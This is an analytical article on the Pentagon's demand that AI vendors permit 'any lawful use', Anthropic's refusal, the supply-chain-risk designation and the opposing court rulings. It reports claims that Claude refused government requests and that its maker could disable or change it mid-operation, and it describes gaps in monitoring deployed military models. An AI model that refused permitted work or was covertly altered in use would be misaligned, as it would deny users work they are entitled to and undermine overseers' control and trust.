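# Pete Hegseth's position that AI vendors may not limit lawful military use

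## Vendor usage policies and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Pete Hegseth is the US Secretary of War and heads the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025). He holds that a company selling artificial intelligence to the military may not use its contract terms to forbid anything the law allows the military to do. He also demands that the military stop buying "woke" AI, the administration's label for models that it says favor progressive social views over accuracy. The two demands concern different parts of an AI product and have different origins. The complaint about bias appears throughout White House documents from 2025, but the objection to vendors' terms is much harder to find in them.

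### Three ways to limit an AI product

Claude, Anthropic's main product, is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then writes text or takes actions on a computer in response to requests. A vendor can use training, safeguards and a usage policy to limit what customers do with such a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how each works on Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

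Anthropic trains Claude with alignment techniques to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. A model trained this way tends to decline some requests. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the same prompt entered twice may produce two different responses.

Safeguards are separate from the model's training. They check activity in real time, and on the commercial product they can sometimes step in when they detect something Anthropic considers harmful. A usage policy is a list in the contract of things the customer agrees not to do. It has no technical effect, but Anthropic's terms for federal buyers make compliance with it a condition of using the service.

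An officer might ask Claude to help plan a strike on an enemy radar station by suggesting where to aim, which munition to use and when to attack. The commercial version might refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, a safeguard might detect the request and block the answer. Even if Claude returns a complete plan, the officer has broken the contract, because Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans the use of Claude for targeting, fire control and battlefield management. Anthropic can then warn the customer, throttle the account or close it.

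Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, handles the strike plan request differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less when they handle classified information, and customers may use them for strategic planning and operational support. Their training therefore probably allows the request. The monitor cannot block it either, because on Claude Gov it only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

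The only remaining limit is Anthropic's usage policy for military users, which the court called "a purely contractual limit." It was looser than the commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the two restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon later disputed. A strike that an officer reviews and orders violates neither ban. A system that used Claude to choose targets and kill with no human oversight would violate the ban on autonomous warfare, but the software would not stop it, and Anthropic might never find out because it can't directly see how the department uses the model.

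Hegseth's demand about lawful use concerns this contract. It is easily confused with his complaint about ideology, which concerns training. In the lawsuit, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A contract permitting every lawful use would not by itself have made the model answer those prompts.

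A usage policy term that forbids only what the law already forbids does not conflict with Hegseth's rule. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," wording that may leave legal monitoring open, while Anthropic's limits on surveillance were broader and had fewer exceptions. The dispute is over terms that go further than the law, and over who decides when to relax them. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment," the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate, a provision that also appeared in an earlier version of its *Usage Policy*.

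### Commercial models in the military before 2026

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, at first through other contractors. One of these, the data-analysis company Palantir, built Claude into work on classified networks. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov on such partner platforms in March 2025.

In July 2025 the department started dealing directly with the model makers. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) records awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop workflows in which AI agents carry out tasks. The office described this as a "commercial-first approach" in which the military would adapt the best models on the market. Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement to build prototypes.

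At that point, nobody at the Pentagon seems to have minded the usage policy. In its announcement of the agreement, Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. The department's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were in force. The court concluded that, before the dispute, the department had not regarded the restrictions as a sign of any security risk. The Pentagon therefore tolerated the terms, though it may not have accepted the principle behind them. A buyer commissioning prototypes has less reason to care about such terms than one deploying a model to its whole workforce.

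The Pentagon took that second step on December 9, 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all its civilians, contractors and military personnel access to commercial models. The first model was a government version of Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed, Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

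Claude was supposed to join them. But when talks on a version for GenAI.mil began in the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. By Anthropic's account, the department then widened the demand later that year to cover every current and future deployment of Claude. The demand predates the January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth made it general policy.

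The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presents the platform's launch as "delivering on the White House's AI Action Plan," so that plan is the natural place to look for the source of Hegseth's position.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan originated in Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term. The order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. Under the order, the country must also develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The barriers in the title are existing government policies, in particular actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order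 on AI. The order does not mention limits that companies place on their own products.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, is a list of recommendations and, as the trade publication Breaking Defense noted, directs no one to do anything. In its single sentence on which LLM developers the government should buy from, the plan recommends changing procurement guidelines so that the government does business only with companies that keep their models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." This standard applies to how a model answers and does not address what an agency may do with the model after buying it.

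About 19 of the recommendations name the Department of Defense. In the section on the department, the White House urged the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" while keeping its use "secure and reliable" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA's unofficial plain-text copy, 2025). It proposed training for staff, a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, a list of workflows to automate, and AI teaching at the Senior Military Colleges. It also proposed agreements with cloud companies that would give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This last proposal is the closest the plan comes to addressing a company's ability to turn the military away, but it covers only who gets computing power first, regardless of how they intend to use it.

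A defender of Hegseth could point to one other passage, in which the White House wanted a proposed government-wide purchasing toolbox to give agencies "ample flexibility to customize models to their own ends." This supports his position, but only weakly, because the passage is about choosing and adapting models from a shared catalog. An agency can adapt a model freely and still have agreed with its vendor not to use it for certain purposes.

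Another passage is more consistent with Anthropic's side of the later dispute. The White House acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake." It proposed a research program under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to address the problem, but did not say whether vendors should withhold their models from such uses in the meantime.

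### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the plan came out. The order makes the plan's sentence on purchasing binding on agencies. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) credits White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan with designing the order.

Trump begins the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* by describing diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts what models produce. He says one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. Agencies may therefore buy only LLMs that developers have built in line with two principles.

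- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool. Its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

New contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that violates them and fails to fix the violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The rules are milder than the title suggests, because vendors can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, and Trump told the budget office to give them "latitude" in how they comply.

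The order covers the armed forces, since its definition of an agency includes the military departments. But Trump told the budget office to make exceptions to the rule on bias "as appropriate for the use of LLMs in national security systems," a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, command of forces and weapons. The order does not address whether a vendor may restrict lawful military uses.

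The budget office then issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. Vought (2025) exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. For the risks of military AI, he referred agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

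Russell Vought, the office's director, also required agencies to request an acceptable use policy, or usage policy, from every vendor bidding to supply an LLM. His guidance describes it as the document in which a developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of its product. The White House was now addressing usage policies, but it treated them as routine paperwork for agencies to collect and did not tell agencies to strike them out.

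### How far the 2025 texts support Hegseth

Hegseth did that four weeks later, in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He opens it by quoting the dominance policy from Executive Order 14179. He cites the Action Plan twice, once for the general aim of an "AI-first" fighting force and once on cooperation with allies. He does not cite the order against "woke AI," and the paragraph containing both of his demands on vendors does not refer to any White House document.

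Half of that paragraph still clearly draws on the July texts. Hegseth rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts," which closely matches the truth-seeking principle from July. In the next sentence he adds the demand about usage policies, which has no counterpart in either July text.

The barriers that the 2025 documents set out to remove were the government's own rules, and the White House wanted them gone so that companies could do as they liked. A vendor's list of forbidden uses might also look like a barrier to dominance, but it is hard to argue that the general policy is enough to justify Hegseth's demand. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes that period as one in which technology firms had a relatively free hand, and he finds presidential concern about contractors "with their own agendas"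 only in directives from June 2026. Hegseth's demand is not inconsistent with the earlier policy, since a customer who insists on certain terms is not regulating anybody, but the case for those terms has to rest on his own arguments.

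## What Hegseth argues

Hegseth has made those arguments in a memorandum, a speech, a social media post and Senate testimony. In all of them, he states his position more than he defends it. He attacked AI models in January, and by the end of February he was attacking a company and its chief executive.

### "Responsible AI" in January

Hegseth presented his AI strategy on January 12, 2026, at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, three days after he signed the memorandum. Most of the speech was about speed and bureaucracy, but one of his six new rules dealt with "responsible AI," which usually means practices for keeping AI safe, fair and accountable. According to the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said the days of "equitable AI" were over. He said responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department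 employs "securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department."

Under this definition, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with an accurate and secure model. Hegseth included no separate test of whether a model is good enough for a particular lawful use.

Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He said the department would judge models on whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications." His next line, "Department of War AI will not be woke. It will work for us," drew the most attention.

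Hegseth did not criticize any company in the speech, and he thanked Google and xAI for supplying their models. The news outlet Semafor treated the speech as a jab at Anthropic. The department was already negotiating with Anthropic over restrictions that existed only in a contract, although the phrase "won't allow", read literally, describes a model trained to refuse requests.

The Department of War memorandum treats model training and contract terms as separate issues under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Hegseth rejected biased models on the grounds that social ideology has no place in the department, but he gave no reason there for rejecting "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He ordered benchmarks for model objectivity (whether a model answers truthfully and without ideological tuning) to address the first issue,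 and contract language permitting "any lawful use" to address the second. In the speech three days later, he replaced "usage policy constraints" with "ideological constraints," which made the two complaints sound like one.

Hegseth also claimed on both occasions that, in the memorandum's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. He did not estimate either risk. He reasoned that military AI is a race, that whoever learns and adopts fastest will win, and that months of approvals and committee meetings are therefore dangerous in themselves.

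Hegseth's claim that speed matters more than alignment was about the department's own delays, and he did not use it to justify the rule on usage policies. It still bears on that rule because the department could use it to answer any vendor who says a model is not ready for some task. That answer would be incomplete, because the claim doesn't distinguish between uses. Speed could easily matter more than alignment when staff use a chatbot for paperwork, but could matter much less when a weapon can fire without human approval.

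### The post of February 27

By late February, the negotiations had broken down over the two restrictions. Hegseth responded on X, demanding "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and saying that this position would never waver. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced his post in its August ruling.

His main charge was that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives." He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and called the company's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling that places Silicon Valley ideology above American lives." He ended by ordering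 the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth's complaint about a veto concerns democratic authority and would apply equally to a company with conservative politics. He cited no evidence for his complaint about motives, which needs it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written a day earlier that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner."

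Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, offered better support for the word "veto". He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, an operation could have had to wait for the company's answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions in any way beyond its usage policy.

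### The Boeing comparison

Hegseth stated the principle most clearly at a hearing on April 30 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Senator Rosen asked him whether a human would always be in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. He began his answer by saying that Anthropic had refused the department's terms, which he said was "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at." He called the company's head "an ideological lunatic" who should not have sole power to decide what the department does.

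The comparison matches the military's general view, as Semafor described it, that AI is like any other weapon or technology the Pentagon buys. But it fits Anthropic's two restrictions only loosely, because Anthropic did not tell the military whom to shoot at. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare concerned whether a human takes part in the decision to kill, and its ban on mass surveillance protected Americans, not enemies. A closer parallel would be Boeing selling an airplane on the condition that nobody flies it without a pilot. The Pentagon might well reject that condition too, but it sounds much more reasonable.

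Hegseth answered Rosen's question by saying, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." He added that this was part of the department's own terms anyway. Earlier in the hearing, he had dismissed the idea of AI operating without a human in the loop as a "classic Anthropic talking point." Rosen pointed to Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. When the committee's chairman, Senator Wicker, suggested that the answer was simply yes, Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely."

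These answers narrow the disagreement considerably. If humans already make every lethal decision, then Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing barely restricted the military's current operations. Hegseth must then object to a company writing the rule, or to what the rule would prevent later. He did not clearly promise that current practice would last, and he kept referring to the law, which can change. In September he announced plans for a new combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The name suggests that the department expects to rely more on autonomous systems, but it doesn't show whether humans will approve each strike.

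### The argument in steps

Hegseth never sets out his whole argument in one place, but his statements fit together roughly like this:

1. The law and accountable officials decide what the military may do.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Armed forces cannot depend on a tool that comes with such a ban.
4. The military should therefore not accept one.

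Amodei accepted that the department makes the military decisions. But this authority does not give officials a claim on every company's product. If Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for mass surveillance, the government's legal powers of surveillance do not change. The government can use another company's model, build its own or assign human analysts.

Whether a vendor takes over part of the military's decision depends on how hard it is to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, and an easily replaced vendor has little veto power. His case is stronger once a model is in use during a war. Claude was already used on classified networks, and Hegseth allowed up to six months to switch to another service. Vague contract terms add to the problem, because an officer unsure whether an automated missile defense counted as "lethal autonomous warfare"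 would have had to interpret a private contract as well as the law.

A senior Pentagon official argued in February that military operations need tools without built-in limitations, according to WRTV's *Hegseth reportedly gives Anthropic deadline to allow unrestricted AI military use*. This argument is most persuasive for a model that might refuse a request during a mission, and less so for a contract term, because the parties did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

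However, the department depends on its vendors for future models. In the January memorandum, Hegseth asked that the department be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. A vendor that dislikes how the military used its last model could withhold the next one. This is probably the best version of the argument about dependence, although Hegseth has not put it this way.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

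Hegseth's most modest conclusion is that the Pentagon will not buy AI with restrictions on lawful use. His premises support this, but he hardly needs them, since a customer can turn down a product for almost any reason. Even the court that ruled against him called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the department's systems.

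Giving up a leading model partly over a ban on autonomous killing might still be a bad choice. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities," and by his own account the ban did not interfere with anything the military was doing. Giving up the model would also lose time, which he had said in January was the greater danger.

He also concludes that every AI contract must permit any lawful use. His order applies to all the department's contracts for AI services, so it covers a program that translates maintenance manuals as well as one that plans strikes. The point about dependence does not justify a rule this broad, because troops in battle don't rely on the translation program. Hegseth would need to add that having different terms in different contracts is unworkable. That is plausible, because he wants leading models on every network in a department of about three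 million people, few of whom could keep track of which vendor forbids what. He would also have to show that uniform terms are worth losing any supplier that refuses them. The rule also relies entirely on the law to restrain military use, and critics say the law has gaps.

The February 27 post relies on a much stronger conclusion, that a supplier that refuses these terms is itself a security risk. The four steps don't support this. A company that writes its limits into a contract has shown that it will refuse openly. To call it a security risk, Hegseth needs evidence that it would also do something harmful, such as tampering with its model or cutting off access during a war.

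Michael tried to fill this gap in a memo dated March 2. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law," which only restates the refusal. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. If true, that is the kind of premise the conclusion requires. The California court found no support for this claim in the government's record, while a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

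### Two complaints called "woke"

In the 2025 White House documents, "woke" AI meant models that give biased answers. By February, the label was also being applied to limits on how AI could be used. Angelo (2026) wrote in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* that the administration had repeatedly condemned AI safeguards as "woke AI." About an hour before Hegseth's February post, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Hegseth did not use the word in his post, but he complained of "the ideological whims of Big Tech."

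A model can meet Hegseth's contract rule but fail his objectivity benchmarks. This would happen if a company trained a model to slip political judgments into intelligence summaries, then sold it with permission for any lawful use. Claude Gov seems to have been the reverse case. Anthropic banned two uses of it, but according to evidence that the court treated as undisputed, outside the negotiations over those bans, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance. *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) asks who should set the rules for military AI, a question that would remain even if every answer Claude gave were perfectly neutral.

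Hegseth's complaints about slanted answers and forbidden uses are best read as one objection, that the developer puts its own values above the mission. In both cases the developer decides what matters on the customer's behalf, and a commander has to work around that decision. This reading makes the most sense of the line "It will work for us." Anthropic gave Hegseth some support when it said that dropping its restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values."

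But a restriction does not have to reflect its maker's values. Anthropic also told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a judgment an engineer with no political opinions could reach. The shared complaint therefore fits the ban on surveillance better than the ban on autonomous weapons.

A slanted answer also does a different kind of harm from a contract term, because it can mislead an officer who doesn't know it is slanted, while both sides can read the term before they sign. Even Trump's order against "woke AI" excuses partisan judgments that users can readily see, and a usage policy is at least as visible.

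## How the "any lawful use" clause works and how it has been enforced

In his January memorandum, Hegseth turned his position into two orders with deadlines. He gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days, until April 9, 2026, to set benchmarks for model objectivity, which then become a primary criterion for choosing models. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department of War buys AI services. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is a different under secretary, responsible for research and engineering.

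The clause gives the department no new legal powers, and anything that was already illegal stays illegal. But a vendor that has signed it can no longer treat a lawful use as a breach of contract, so it can't warn the customer or cut off service on that ground.

Hegseth did not define "lawful" or specify who decides when the department and a vendor disagree. The department's lawyers would presumably judge first, and a vendor that cannot see how the military uses its model would rarely know when it had something to dispute. In the same memorandum, Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Many limits on military AI, including the main one on autonomous weapons, are department policy rather than statute.

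### An autonomous weapon under the clause

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers. An operator sends it to a defined area and activates it. An AI model then identifies a vehicle as a launcher, checks that it meets criteria the commander set in advance, and fires without anyone approving the individual shot.

Directive 3000.09 permits such a weapon under certain conditions. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but a person does not have to approve each strike. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send the drone.

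Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions, and lawyers have to review it under the law of war. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review when the military need is urgent. Some defensive weapons, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, don't need that review.

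Once the drone has passed these steps, using it in an otherwise legal attack is a lawful use, and under the clause the vendor has no contractual ground to object. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare excluded this kind of weapon, although the department's own rules allow it. Under the ban, the same attack would breach the contract, no matter how well the drone did in testing or who approved it. To comply, the Air Force would have to make an operator confirm each target or install another company's model.

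If the Air Force skipped the review, it would violate the directive. But violating an internal policy is not necessarily illegal, so a vendor that had accepted the clause might still have no claim.

The department can also rewrite the directive. President Trump ordered an update in NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies, though the January 2023 version is still the latest known. If a new version removes a safeguard, vendors that signed the clause will have agreed to more uses without any change to their contracts.

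### Companies that accepted

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks.

OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27, within hours of Hegseth's post against Anthropic, and published the main terms. The terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit would not stop the launcher-hunting drone, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve the shot. A few days later OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

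OpenAI also kept control of the safety software around its models and agreed to supply them only through the cloud, which it said would keep them from running on board a weapon. This restriction is more practical than the one on autonomous weapons, because a drone can't use the model without a connection. But a model in a data center could still pick targets and send them to a weapon. In an internal memo that a news site published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater."

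OpenAI's deal suggests that a vendor can accept the clause and still keep some control through how it delivers its product. Anthropic, which wanted to keep its limits in the usage policy, is the only company known to have refused the department's terms outright.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Heck's account of the meeting as undisputed. By her account, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable" and did not claim that its models were unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any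 other agency.

He also said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats seem contradictory, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the other that it is too important to lose. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a product can be both if the military depends on it and the supplier can limit it. That reply fits Hegseth's complaint about a veto, but it fits much less well with Michael's claim a week later that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, because forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would make little sense.

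Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

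Agencies outside the dispute began to comply immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Treasury ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

### Two designations under two laws

The formal notice, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

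By designating Anthropic, the department could end its contract with the company and also keep other contractors, such as Palantir, from using Claude in work for the military.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress passed in 2010 for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies |
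| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

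Both laws required Hegseth to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. One law uses the term "an adversary" and the other "any person", which is one reason the two courts could reach opposite results without directly contradicting each other about the statutes.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26, and the government appealed that order in April. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the designation and the February orders were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, which the First Amendment protects.

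Much of her evidence came from the government's own files. The only written justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. During the lawsuit, the government backed away from the memo's warning about tampering with deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

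Lin contrasted the government's remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, with how officials had behaved. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and in the spring the government had begun working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. The National Security Agency was reportedly among the first agencies to deploy it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

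She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." In his memo, Michael raised the possibility of hidden biases in the model, but the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use. The government's files include no explanation of why those tests would miss such biases, and they list no less intrusive measures that the department considered. Hegseth and the department conceded that they made procedural errors.

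Lin ruled separately on Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but it does not let him forbid, for example, a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

The ruling still lets the Pentagon insist on the clause and decline to buy from any vendor that rejects it, so it does not protect vendors' usage policies. Anthropic also lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his authority.

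### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

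In June the department reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions and rejected both in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. He wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

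Lin had described what seem to be some of the same events very differently. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not involve Claude Gov. Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation in a comment to another vendor, but identified no attempt to stop that use. Amodei told the department before the February orders that Anthropic had no objection to it. These facts weaken Katsas's examples, but they do not refute his broader point that a vendor which trains its values into a model may produce one that refuses an order.

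That point is hard to confine to Anthropic, however. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that the same is true of the models the department buys from Anthropic's competitors.

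The legal question was whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, the test is Anthropic's conduct, regardless of its reasons.

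Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this issue. She concluded from the law's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." A company that openly writes a restriction into its contract does not fit that description. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce its contract terms becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" whenever the department considers those terms unreasonably restrictive.

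The text partly supports both readings. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and data theft.

Henderson's worry about the consequences is persuasive because almost every software license restricts use in some way. Under the majority's reading, a license that caps the number of users would "deny" use to everyone above the cap. That would not make every such license a security risk, since the secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't work. But the majority also held that courts owe the department more deference on national security questions, so these findings may be hard to challenge.

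### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts disagree most directly about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded the company because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential," not because it supported more regulation of AI. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the department used the designation to enforce the clause, and section 4713 allows it to do so.

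Lin also ruled that fair procedure required the government to give Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. But Katsas was satisfied that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterward. The 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

Together, the rulings leave Hegseth with a narrower penalty than the one he announced in February. The department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot order those contractors to end their unrelated business with Anthropic. A shipbuilder could therefore use Claude for its payroll but not for a design it is preparing under a Navy contract.

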